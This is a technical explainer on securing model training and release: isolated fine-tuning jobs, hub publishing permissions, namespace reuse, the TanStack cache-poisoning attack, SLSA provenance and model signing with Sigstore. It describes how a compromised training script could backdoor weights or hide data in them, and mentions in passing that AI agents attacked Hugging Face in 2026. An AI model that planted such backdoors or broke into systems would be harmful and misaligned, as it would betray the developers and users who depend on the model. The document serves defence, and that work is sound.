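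Some GPU providers make this difficult. A Wiz study of storage at six smaller clouds, summarised in the newsletter tl;dr sec, found that only three offered keys restricted to reading or to a single bucket, and only two recorded access to individual files. Where a provider can't restrict keys, a trusted outside machine can copy the inputs to the training machine and collect the output, so that the training machine never holds a storage key. Many storage services can also issue a temporary web address for one file.

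Outbound connections are blocked by default, except those to the storage service and perhaps to a server that collects training measurements. Allowing more destinations can undo much of the benefit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran their control system on public services, which an ordinary company's firewall may well allow.

The last part is a release step on a separate machine. The training machine can only submit files to the release machine, which checks them and passes them on. It can also record which job made each file, in the style of SLSA, a graded standard for build records.

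### One fine-tuning job

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 customer-support conversations. She trains an adapter with about 42 million weights, which takes up about 84 megabytes.

1. She writes a job description that gives the hashes of the base model, the dataset, the training script and the machine image. A colleague reads the changes to the script.
2. The fetching service checks the files. It accepts the dataset only as plain data, with no loading script, and a scanner looks for credentials in the conversations. This scan runs on a disposable machine too, because it opens files from outside.
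3. The cluster starts a new virtual machine with one GPU and attaches the inputs as read-only. The machine's identity can write to a single folder and expires after eight hours.
4. Training takes six hours. The script sends its loss values, which measure the model's errors, to the measurement server and saves the adapter in the output folder.
5. The cluster deletes the machine and cancels its identity.
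6. The release machine opens the folder. It accepts one safetensors file and checks that the names and dimensions of its tensors are right for this adapter. It ignores any configuration, tokenizer or chat template from the job and uses reviewed copies.
7. After tests on yet another machine, a person approves the adapter for release.

The sixth step would block a malicious pickle or chat template in the job's output. The tests need to run on a separate machine because a compromised training script could otherwise falsify their results.

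Conversion fits this design even better. It needs no network access once the inputs have arrived, and often no GPU. A team can also run the same conversion on two separate machines and compare the hashes of the outputs. Liu and Tsai reproduced GGUF files, which suggests that this is practical if the team records the exact software and settings. Training rarely produces identical bytes twice, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order on each run.

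Reviewing every script is hard during exploratory work, because a researcher who changes hers twenty times a day won't wait for a colleague to read each version. She can experiment on a less restricted machine that holds no publishing credentials, as long as nobody releases the results. Once she settles on a script, she reruns it as an isolated job and releases that output. This may double the cost of the final run, which is easy to accept for an adapter that trains in six hours but much harder for a month of training on a large cluster.

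### What a compromised training script could still do

If the colleague missed something in step one, or a package the script imports contains malware, the malicious code can't find a hub token, open a tunnel to its author or install itself for the next job. But it still has full control of the training.

The most serious possibility is that the script plants a backdoor. It can add its own examples to the data in memory, so the dataset on disk still has the right hash. The resulting adapter has the right format and dimensions, and the record correctly names the job that made it. Isolation doesn't prevent this. The defences are to review the script and its packages beforehand and to test for altered behaviour afterwards, though those tests have limits.

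The script can also try to leak data through the measurement server. If the server accepts one kilobyte a second, the job can send about 22 megabytes in six hours. At that rate the 16-gigabyte base model would take 185 days, so limiting traffic protects large weights very well. It does little to protect a password or a few thousand conversations. The server should accept only a fixed set of numbers at a fixed rate, which greatly reduces how much data can leak but doesn't prevent leaks entirely.

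Publishing the weights gives the script another way to leak training data. It could hide the data in the adapter, and the script's author could collect it later by downloading the model. With one hidden bit in each of the 42 million weights, the adapter has room for about 5 megabytes, or some 2,600 conversations of 2 kilobytes each. Rounding the weights slightly before release would erase data stored in the least significant bits, but an attacker could store it in other ways. Developers therefore need to protect sensitive training data before the job starts, for example by removing names and account numbers.

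Finally, the script can attack the machine it runs on, as the agents did at Hugging Face. How hard that is depends on the kind of isolation.

### Containers, virtual machines and confidential computing

| Type of isolation | What separates a job from the rest | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Restrictions that the host's operating system enforces | Jobs share the core of that system, so one flaw can expose all of them | Very little |
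| Virtual machine | Its own operating system, with a small program below it that divides up the hardware | Whoever controls the host can usually read the job's memory | Slower starts, and often a whole GPU for each job |
| Confidential virtual machine | The same, plus memory that the processor encrypts | Malicious code inside the job, and some physical attacks | Suitable hardware, slower data transfers and more setup |

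Containers are a weak barrier against hostile code, especially when they use GPUs. In 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a GPU, that could let a malicious container take over its host. An earlier Wiz study showed that malicious models could cross from one customer's workload to another's, and Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problem, according to SC Media. Containers are still useful for packaging software, and a team can run one inside each virtual machine.

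Confidential computing protects a job from the host and its operator, unlike containers and virtual machines, which mostly protect the host from the job. The processor encrypts the job's memory and signs a statement of exactly which software started. A key server outside the cloud checks this statement before releasing the key that decrypts the model. An administrator at the cloud provider, or someone who has stolen the administrator's account, therefore can't get the key simply by starting a different program.

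This might have prevented the second Fireworks breach, which came through a cloud provider, if the attackers read memory or disks from outside, or if the customer data had been available only to approved software. It would not have helped if they logged in to a running development machine that could already read the data. Fireworks' public description isn't detailed enough to tell whether it would have prevented the breach.

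Confidential computing also doesn't protect against the compromised training script, which runs inside the encrypted area with everything else. Attackers with physical access to the server may also be able to defeat the encryption. TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers published in October 2025, extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000.

For most teams, one virtual machine per job is the best choice. Confidential computing is worth the trouble when a laboratory trains valuable unreleased weights on rented hardware, but the network restrictions and the separate release step should come first because they also work against malicious code in the job.

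Someone who fine-tunes alone can get a good part of this protection without building a cluster. She rents a new machine for each job and copies the model and data to it from her own computer, without logging in to the hub from the rented machine. She should also turn off SSH agent forwarding, which lets programs on the remote machine use her keys while she is connected. When training ends, she copies back only the safetensors file and deletes the machine. Copying a model is slow on a home connection, so if the base model is public, she can download it directly to the rented machine without a token and upload only her data.

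## Controlling who and what can publish a release

After an isolated training job leaves a clean file on a release machine, someone still has to publish it. Users download the file from a repository on a hub, so anyone who can write to that repository can change what they receive.

### What a thief can do with write access

A model repository on Hugging Face is a Git repository, and most users get their files from its default branch, `main`. When a program requests a model by name alone, the hub sends the newest revision on that branch. An attacker who adds one commit to `main` therefore changes what every such program receives at its next download, even if the program hasn't been updated in years. A program that pins a specific revision keeps getting the old files.

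Replacing the weights is fairly conspicuous, because users who already have the model must download gigabytes again. Text files are easier to change unnoticed. Download tools usually fetch only changed files, so a new chat template of a few kilobytes arrives almost instantly and affects every conversation that uses it. A thief can also add a Python file and point the configuration to it, but this code runs only for users who have turned on `trust_remote_code`. Models that have always needed that option are probably the best targets, since their users have already agreed to run whatever code the repository contains.

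A stolen account's role determines how many repositories the thief can damage. According to Hugging Face, members with the write role can create, delete or rename any repository in the organisation. A thief with that role could delete a repository and create a new one under the same name, which would destroy the public record of earlier revisions. This attack is easy to notice, because downloads pinned to a deleted commit fail. The thief could stay undetected for longer by keeping the history and giving the malicious commit an ordinary message. A stolen contributor account is much less dangerous, because contributors can modify only the repositories they created.

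The write role also lets a member manage a repository's trusted publishers, the build jobs that can upload without a stored token. A thief with a stolen session might add their own build job, and could keep getting one-hour tokens after the owner had changed her password and revoked all her tokens. Hugging Face logs every addition, so an owner who suspects a theft should check the list of trusted publishers as well as her tokens.

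### Whether thieves have altered established models

Attackers have used stolen access to publish malicious versions of established software packages, including Axios and LiteLLM. The malicious Hugging Face models described earlier were imitations or newly published files, not established open-weight releases altered through their publishers' accounts. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company found no evidence of changes to public models.

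Someone may still have used stolen publishing access to release altered weights without being noticed. Researchers mostly find malicious models by looking for code that attacks the user's machine, and changing only the weights leaves no such code. To detect the change, someone would have to notice an unfamiliar commit or compare hashes, and few users seem to do either.

Attacks that alter a model's weights may also be rarer than attacks on packages because ordinary criminals gain less from them. A malicious package can steal passwords from thousands of machines within hours, while altered weights in a safetensors file can't run any code. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor in a product has different priorities and would try harder to stay hidden.

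### Registering a publisher's old name

An attacker can sometimes take over a model's address without stealing anything. *Model Namespace Reuse*, a 2025 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account's name. The new owner can then upload a model under the old model's name, and programs that still use that name will download the replacement.

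If a publisher deletes its account, requests for its model fail until an attacker recreates the account and uploads a replacement, so users have some chance of noticing. If the publisher moved its models to a new organisation first, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. The redirect stops once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, and users then get the attacker's model. SC Media points out that this may draw less suspicion because the model is never unavailable.

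Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud platforms that let customers deploy Hugging Face models from a catalogue. On Google's Vertex AI, the researchers looked for models that Google still marked as verified although the publisher's account no longer existed. They registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control of its container, which had limited access to the rest of the cloud environment.

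The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science, also offered several models whose publishers' names were available to register. A search of GitHub found thousands of repositories that referred to such models, sometimes as a default setting that a user might never see. The attack could work against these repositories, but Unit 42 reported no victims.

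Google responded to the February 2025 report by scanning its catalogue every day for models without a publisher and blocking their deployment. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but its report includes no reply from either and concludes that the risk remained. Google's scan can only protect people who deploy through Vertex AI, and does not cover GitHub scripts that download models directly from the hub.

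Specifying a full commit hash stops the substitution, because the attacker's new repository doesn't contain the old commit and the download fails. Unit 42 also recommends searching code for model names, including in comments and default values. Publishers can prevent the problem with less effort. A laboratory that changes its name should keep the old organisation registered, even if it is empty. Someone tidying up after a merger could easily delete it without knowing that thousands of programs still use the address.

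### Three ways to publish

Developers usually release a model by uploading it from a laptop with a write token. This takes one command, and anyone who steals the token or a logged-in session can do the same.

A laboratory can require a second person to approve each release. The approver can't inspect 16 gigabytes of numbers, but can compare the weight file's hash with that of the file the evaluation team tested, check which other files have changed, and read the template and configuration in full. This takes perhaps ten minutes and would catch somebody swapping the weights after the tests, but not an attacker who altered them before the tests.

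Approval helps only if nobody can publish without it. If the engineer still has a write token on her laptop, anyone who steals it can upload a release without the colleague ever receiving a request. The two people should also work on separate machines. Even then, the same attack could compromise both, because one poisoned package can infect several people in a company, as one did at OpenAI in May.

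The third route is to publish through a build service that uses a short-lived identity. On Hugging Face, the owner can restrict a trusted publisher to a particular code repository, branch and workflow file (the list of steps for an automated job). Hugging Face recommends setting all three and requires each to match exactly. It attributes the resulting commits to a system user labelled `[OIDC]`, with a reference to the job's identity. If a team always publishes this way, a commit to `main` under an employee's name should prompt an investigation.

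| Route | What an attacker needs | What might reveal a bad release | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload from a laptop | One write token or logged-in session | Someone reading the commit history | Very little |
| Second person's approval | Two accounts, or a way around the approval | A wrong hash, or an unexpected change in a text file | A colleague's time, and delays when nobody is available |
| Build service with a short-lived identity | Control of the code or settings that the job uses | Review of the job's code, or an alert on unusual releases | Initial setup, and a build service to maintain |

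Combining the second and third routes is better than using either alone. The release job starts only after a colleague has approved the change, and nobody keeps a personal write token.

### What hubs and registries offer

Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes how organisations on Team and Enterprise plans can use resource groups to limit which members can access which repositories. A laboratory could put its public releases in a group that only two or three people can write to, and let everyone else work in another. Hugging Face's *Changelog* adds that service accounts, which organisations own and use for automated jobs, can join these groups and get access only through fine-grained tokens.

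Roles, groups and trusted publishers control who may upload, but none of them requires a second person to approve each upload. A team that wants this can require approval on its code host before changes reach the branch that the hub trusts. The hub then doesn't need its own approval feature, but the protection depends on someone configuring both sites correctly.

Teams that publish through a build service may still be using long-lived credentials. Hugging Face's *GitHub Actions* describes a setup in which the service stores a write token as a secret and uses it for every upload. Teams with this setup should replace the stored token with a trusted publisher.

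The one-hour limit can be too short for uploading a large model. At one gigabit a second, a job can upload at most 450 gigabytes in an hour. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 810 gigabytes and would take almost two hours. Hugging Face says long jobs should request another token, because the first can't be renewed. The hour starts when the job exchanges its identity for a token, so a job that runs long tests should do this after them, just before the upload.

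The npm registry now offers staged publishing, a control aimed more directly at malicious releases. An uploaded version waits for review before users can install it. According to npm's documentation, this is the default for trusted publishers set up after 3 September 2026, though maintainers can still allow direct publishing. Trusted publishers set up before 20 May keep publishing directly unless someone changes their settings. The new default therefore gives little protection to established projects, which are the most valuable to attackers.

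### What SLSA's levels mean

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source, build service and steps that produced a file. SLSA grades how much a user can rely on such records. The table follows SLSA's *Build*, which defines four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| Build L1 | A record of how the publisher built the package, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as a build from the wrong version of the source | Anyone can easily forge the record |
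| Build L2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record itself | The package came from that service and hasn't changed since | Tampering during the build |
| Build L3 | A service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing secret away from the steps users define | Strong evidence that the official source and process produced the package | Malicious source code, and rare attacks on the build service itself |

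If an attacker changes a package after the build service has signed it, an L2 record exposes the change because the hash no longer matches. But if the attacker's code is already running when the build service makes the package, the service signs the malicious version and the L2 record matches it. L3 is meant to keep such code from getting in through another build or reaching the signing secret.

The levels don't measure the quality of the source code, so a careless or malicious developer can get an L3 record for a dangerous program.

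### How attackers published through TanStack's build service

TanStack used trusted publishing on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote a post-mortem on the day of the May 2026 attack, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. It describes how they got their code into the release job:

1. On 10 May the attackers made their own copy of a TanStack repository and renamed it, which kept it out of searches for copies. The next morning they used it to propose a change titled "WIP: simplify history build".
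2. One of TanStack's workflows automatically built the proposed code to measure the size of the finished packages. It used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which runs with the main repository's context and skips the approval that GitHub asks for when a newcomer proposes code. Another workflow used the ordinary `pull_request` trigger and never ran, because nobody approved it.
3. The proposed code altered the build cache, a store of packages that later jobs reuse to save time. The workflow saved the altered cache at 11:29 UTC, under exactly the name that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attackers removed all changes from their proposal and closed it.
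4. At 19:15 a maintainer merged a legitimate fix from someone else. This started the release workflow, which restored the cache and ran the attackers' code.
5. The code took the job's identity token from the build service's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The first malicious versions appeared at 19:20. A second legitimate merge had started another release job, and a second set followed at 19:26.

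In those six minutes the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. They didn't need write access to TanStack's repository. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that they left the publishing workflow unchanged. A reviewer who read the whole main branch that evening would have found nothing wrong.

The workflow's author had foreseen part of the danger and meant the job that built outsiders' code to have read-only permissions, with a separate job posting the results. But GitHub's cache uses a different internal token, so the read-only setting didn't stop the job from saving a poisoned cache. Linsley says this was a known weakness in GitHub Actions, which a researcher had documented in 2024. When he wrote his account that same day, he still had to confirm from the logs that the size-measuring job had called the cache component, as he believed.

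TanStack had no alert on its own publishing, and an outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first malicious release. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the malicious versions because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. Users could still install those versions until npm's staff intervened. Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky that the malware made the project's tests fail. The normal publishing step never ran, and the odd releases attracted attention. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

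### Why the attestations were valid

The malicious packages carried provenance attestations that passed every cryptographic check. The attackers used the release job's real identity token to get a signature from Sigstore, a public signing service that accepts such tokens. The attestations correctly named the repository, workflow, branch and build service, because the attackers' code was running inside TanStack's release job.

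In his first report, Kurmi described these as valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. In its analysis of the attack, the SLSA project (2026) says npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, because GitHub's ordinary jobs can share a cache and expose their signing identity to the code they run. The project has an interest in defending its highest level, but Level 3 required the missing isolation before the attack, and a service that met that requirement would have blocked the poisoned cache.

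GitHub users can reach L3 by building with a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing their own. The people who control that workflow then have to be trustworthy, and a mistake of theirs may harm every project that relies on it.

Provenance is still useful against a thief who has only a publishing token, as in the March attack on LiteLLM. If LiteLLM had attached provenance to all its releases and users had required it, their installers would have rejected the malicious versions. The check has to name the expected repository and build service, because an attacker can get valid provenance from their own repository. The check still fails when the attackers' code runs inside the project's own release job, as it did at TanStack.

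SLSA also has a newer set of requirements for source code, the Source Track, which can record whether somebody reviewed a change before it was merged. That would make it harder to publish through a stolen code-host account. It probably wouldn't have exposed the TanStack attack, since the source on the main branch was clean.

### Which settings would have stopped the attack

Linsley considers the unsafe trigger, the shared cache and the exposed identity token all necessary to the attack, so fixing any one of them would have stopped this version of it.

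| Setting | Effect on the TanStack attack | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build outsiders' code only with the `pull_request` trigger | Stops it: the code waits for approval and can't write to the release cache | Automatic comments and measurements need a separate job |
| Use no shared cache in the release job | Stops it: the malicious files never reach the release | Slower releases |
| Allow only a separate publishing job to request an identity token | Probably stops it: the tests failed, so that job wouldn't have started | Malware that passes the tests could alter the package before the hand-over |
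| Hold each release for a person's approval | Probably stops it: nobody had planned these releases | Someone must check every release, and may approve out of habit |
| Alert when a failed job publishes something | Doesn't stop it, but shortens the exposure | Misses malware that lets the tests pass |
| Restrict the trusted publisher to one branch and workflow | None: the token came from the right branch and workflow | Still blocks jobs from other branches |

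Removing the cache from release jobs is the best of these for a small team. It might add five minutes to a release, which hardly matters to someone who publishes twice a month, and it also protects against cache attacks that start elsewhere. Separating the jobs is also worth doing but needs more care, because the publishing job must not run any of the project's own code, or the attacker still gets the token.

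TanStack deleted its caches within hours and later removed the `pull_request_target` trigger. According to the SLSA project, it also introduced phishing-resistant login, began scanning its workflows automatically, and pinned the workflows' outside components to commit hashes. Pinning protects a project when somebody changes a component that many projects trust. It would not have stopped this attack, because the attackers didn't tamper with any of those components. devtake reports that TanStack is also reducing the number of people who can publish its packages. There were seven, and an attacker could have used any one of their accounts.

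Model publishers who adopt trusted publishing take on the same risk. If a laboratory's release workflow restores a cache that outsiders can write to, an attacker could get a Hugging Face token through a job that has the correct code repository, branch and workflow. Each token covers one model repository, but the attacker could request one for every model repository that accepts the job. A laboratory with 30 models should therefore avoid giving one workflow access to all of them.

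### Why provenance is harder for models

People can check a software build by repeating it. The SLSA project describes rebuilders, independent groups that build a package from the same source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible (the same inputs always give the same bytes), a rebuilder can compare its copy with the published package. A clean rebuild of a poisoned package would differ from the original, even if that package had a valid attestation.

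Hardly anyone can do this for the training of a large model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

Repeating the training would take about 500,000 hours on a GPU that averages 400 trillion operations a second. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. Anyone repeating it would also need all the training data, which many laboratories don't release.

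The retrained model would probably still have different bytes from the original, as repeated training runs usually do, so a mismatch is little evidence of tampering. A rebuilder could compare the two models' test scores instead, but a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one if the tests don't include its trigger.

A training run can still have an attestation that records the hashes of the code, the data and the finished weights, and which cluster ran the training. But outsiders can't check a hash against data they don't have. The laboratory also usually controls the cluster, so its engineers may be able to change both the run and the record. The strong guarantees of L3 would require a signing system that those engineers can't control.

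Long training runs often stop and restart from a saved snapshot, and a fine-tune starts from weights that somebody else trained. The attestation has to list that snapshot or base model as an input, but it is only as informative as the record of where those weights came from. Many base models have no such record, so a fine-tuner can document her own six-hour job accurately and still not know what happened in the months of training before it.

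Conversion is much easier to check because it needs no training data, usually takes minutes or hours, and can often be repeated exactly, as Liu and Tsai found. If a publisher's build service converts the weights and an outsider repeats the conversion before the release, an attacker would have to compromise both machines in the same way to avoid detection, or change the weights or the conversion program before either conversion started.

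It makes sense for most model publishers to begin there. They can attach a full attestation that records the hash of the original weights, the exact conversion program and its settings, so that anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the conversion. For training, they can publish what they know about the code and data, and users will have to decide how far to trust the laboratory. A company that serves quantised models to customers can do the conversion itself, which also means it doesn't have to trust an unfamiliar account on the hub.

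## Signing model files and verifying the signature

A signature lets users check a model's files without trusting the site that hosts them. If a thief steals a laboratory's write token but not the credential it uses to sign releases, the thief can upload altered weights, but they won't match the signature, and anyone who checks it will find out. Signing is also far easier than documenting a training run because it needs only the finished files.

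The main format for signing model files is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, 2025) describes it as one signature over all of a model's files, whatever their format or size.

### From many files to one signature

The signing program does the following:

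1. It calculates a hash of every file, normally with SHA-256. It can also divide very large files into pieces and hash each piece.
2. It lists the path and hash of each file in a manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software files, and signs the statement. An envelope format called DSSE keeps the statement and the signature together.
4. It adds the material that a verifier will need, such as a public key or certificate, and saves everything as a small separate file, usually named `model.sig`. The model's own files don't change.

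Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older signing methods work poorly for models. Signing the whole model as one block forces users to download and hash all of it even when they need only part. Signing each file separately is worse because an attacker can combine validly signed files from different releases, for example new weights with an old chat template. A signed manifest specifies which files belong together. It also lets someone who uses only the safetensors files skip the pickle copies, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

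### Keys, certificates and hardware devices

The simplest signing credential is a private key in a file. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the standard signing tool, shows how to create one with a single command. Malware that searches a laptop for SSH keys could copy this file just as easily. The thief could then sign any number of models on their own computer, leaving no record for the owner to find. After a theft, the owner has to give every user a new public key and sign the old models again.

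An organisation's certificate adds a statement from a certificate authority about who owns the key. A company can run this authority itself, give each team its own certificate, and replace a certificate without asking users to trust anything new. But the private key is still a long-lived secret. OpenAI had to replace its app-signing certificates in May after malware reached the repositories that held them. The authority can revoke a certificate if its key is stolen, but this helps only users whose software checks for revocations.

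A hardware device can store the signing key and produce signatures without releasing the key. The signing tool supports such devices through a standard interface called PKCS #11. Malware can't copy the key, but it can use the device to sign files while the device is connected and unlocked. The tool can also read the device's PIN from a file, which is convenient for automated jobs but lets malware on that machine unlock the device and sign files whenever it is connected. The device belongs in the release machine, or in a drawer between releases, not in a laptop that an engineer uses to try out new packages.

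### Signing with a login through Sigstore

Sigstore, the public service that also signed TanStack's packages, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

1. The signing tool creates a new key pair for this one signature. The signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated job presents its identity token.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model.
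3. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log to which it can only add entries, and returns proof of the new entry.
5. The tool saves the certificate and this proof in `model.sig`. A verifier can later confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so the signature still works after the certificate has expired.

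A thief who searches the signer's laptop the next day won't find a signing key, so he has to log in as the signer or take over the job that signs the model files. A stolen browser session for the signer's Google or GitHub account might be enough, so it is safer to sign from an account that stays logged out between releases.

The log makes misuse visible. A laboratory that publishes two models a month knows which entries to expect under its name, so an extra one means somebody else has signed something. Sigstore advises signers to watch for such entries and is developing a monitor that runs on GitHub Actions. The log contains hashes rather than models, so the laboratory may still have to find the bad file.

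Monitoring also needs some upkeep. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* warns that the log server introduced in 2025 will eventually shut down after a 2026 server replaces it, and a monitor tied to one address would then miss new signatures. A company can run a private Sigstore service to hide from outsiders when it signs unreleased models, but then outsiders can't help spot misuse.

| Signing credential | What a thief needs | How the owner might notice misuse | Main cost |
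|---|---|---|---|
| Private key in a file | A copy of the file, and its password if it has one | Usually only when somebody finds a bad model | Very little, until a theft forces every user to change keys |
| Organisation's certificate | A copy of the private key behind it | The same | Running or paying for a certificate authority |
| Key in a hardware device | The device and its PIN, or control of a machine where it is unlocked | The signing machine's own records, if the thief hasn't altered them | Buying the device, and extra work to use it in automated jobs |
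| Sigstore identity | The signer's login, or control of the job that signs | An unexpected entry in the public log | Dependence on Sigstore and the login provider, and a public record of each signing |

For most open-weight publishers, Sigstore is the best of these, because a release is public anyway and the log gives them a chance of noticing a theft. The hardware device is better for a publisher that must sign offline.

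### Checking a 140-gigabyte model

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. According to Red Hat, Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 gigabytes, so suppose the model's repository has seven weight files and a dozen small files.

Verification has to read every byte. From a solid-state drive that delivers 2 gigabytes a second, this takes

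140 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 70 seconds.

A processor core that hashes 500 megabytes a second would need 280 seconds to hash a 140-gigabyte model. The tool can hash files in parallel, however, and with seven cores the drive becomes the bottleneck. A hard disk that reads 200 megabytes a second would take almost 12 minutes. Downloading the model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, so on a faster drive the check adds roughly 6% to the wait. The signature covers only the short manifest, so checking it takes a fraction of a second at any model size.

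Suppose an attacker changes one byte in the fourth weight file. The model probably still loads and answers normally, and the signature on the manifest is still valid because nobody has touched `model.sig`. But the fourth file's SHA-256 hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so verification fails. When Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed Granite model and checked it again, the tool reported "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch". Sigstore's *Releases* says that since version 1.1.0 the error also gives details of the cause. The user can then replace one 20-gigabyte file instead of downloading the whole model again.

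Those release notes also describe a bug in version 1.0 of the command-line tool, which version 1.0.1 fixed. After a check failed, the tool went on to print a message that verification had passed, and it returned the exit code for success. A person might have noticed the contradiction, but an automated job that looked only at the exit code would have accepted the altered model. Anyone who builds verification into a release or deployment job should test it with a deliberately damaged copy of the model, and repeat the test after updating the tool.

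Seventy seconds may seem too long for a server that has to start new copies of a model quickly, and it is tempting to check a random sample instead. Liu and Tsai give the probability that such a sample catches an attacker, in their case for checks on quantised files. If the attacker has changed m of N pieces and the verifier checks k of them, it is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the 140 gigabytes in 140 pieces and one altered piece, checking 14 pieces catches the change only 10% of the time. A better way to save time is to check the model in full once, store it where servers can read but not write, and let them load it from there. This relies on nobody else being able to write to that storage, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking again just before loading where possible.

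### Naming the expected signer

The attacker in this example could also replace the hash in the manifest, but that would invalidate the signature. He would do better to sign a new manifest with his own account. Anyone with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so his altered model would pass every cryptographic test.

IBM's instructions for its Granite models show how to prevent this. The user tells the tool to accept only a signature from `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, with the signer's identity confirmed by IBM's own login service. Without the address, the tool would accept a stranger's signature, and without the login service, it might rely on another provider to confirm who owns the address. The standard tool requires the user to specify a signer.

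The user also has to learn the right identity from somewhere the attacker can't change. IBM publishes its identity on its own website. If a publisher listed it only in the model's README file, a thief with a write token could replace the weights, signature and expected identity in one upload. A company that checks models automatically should store the expected identity in its own settings and treat any change as suspicious until the publisher confirms it elsewhere.

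IBM's command ignores the `.git` folder and the `.gitattributes` file, so the signature doesn't cover them. The `.git` folder holds Git's records and settings, and can include programs that Git runs automatically. A normal download from a hub doesn't copy these programs from the publisher, so the risk in that case is small. Someone who receives the model as an archive containing a `.git` folder should delete the folder, even if verification succeeds.

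Other exceptions are more dangerous. Since version 1.1.0, users have been able to tell the tool to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list. An attacker could then add a chat template or a pickle file without causing an error, and whether it did harm would depend on which files the loading software used. Signers can also exclude files from the signature, and the tool can skip the same files during verification. Users should read the list of exceptions before relying on a verification result. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, signing the weights, code and metadata together and checking all of them when the model runs would have prevented the attack it demonstrates, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

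### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. These include a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match Meta's originals. Signed models carry a badge on the website, but users have to download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate with separate commands and run the check themselves.

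IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. HiddenLayer lists Kaggle among the hubs adopting OMS, while OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with a prototype. In the prototype, the hub automatically signs each model at upload under the uploader's identity, verifies the signature and shows the result on the page.

Automatic signing would get many more models signed, since publishers wouldn't have to do anything. It would protect against changes after the upload and against accounts that imitate a well-known publisher. It would do much less against a stolen account, because the hub would sign the thief's upload under the owner's name. The hub would also vouch for its users' identities, so an attacker who controlled the hub might be able to sign as any of them. Publishers could find those signatures in the public log, but a laboratory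 with valuable models should sign them itself before uploading.

Signatures seem to be very rare on Hugging Face. One developer, whose small tool *modelvet* scans downloaded models and looks for OMS signatures, describes them as "essentially unadopted" there in 2026, but this is an impression supported by one example. Nobody seems to have published a 2026 count of popular repositories with signatures, and there is no sign that Hugging Face checks OMS signatures by default.

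Older studies looked at a different method, signing Git commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' keys, so outsiders could not easily check the signatures, and the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid.

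Low adoption makes existing signatures less effective. An attacker who replaces a signed model can delete `model.sig`, and on a hub where almost nothing is signed, few users will wonder why it is missing. A missing signature on one of NVIDIA's recent models in the company's catalogue would be a clear warning. A user can configure the download job to reject unsigned models from any publisher that signs consistently.

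Companies can benefit from signing without waiting for publishers to sign their models. A team that has reviewed a third-party model can sign the exact files it approved with the company's own key, and set the company's servers to reject any others. This would close the gap in KServe, whose default download helper doesn't verify what it fetches. Red Hat's *Release Notes* announce support for signing and verifying models, along with a Model Validation Operator, an add-on for Red Hat's cluster platform. For a company that serves open-weight models, an internal signature is probably the most useful kind at present. It protects the model once the team approves it, but can't show that the file was genuine when the team downloaded it.

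### What a valid signature can't show

A signature shows that a particular person or job approved these exact files. The signer may not have examined them, so the model's weights may still contain hidden behaviour. The Coalition for Secure AI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and that publishers still have to test for these.

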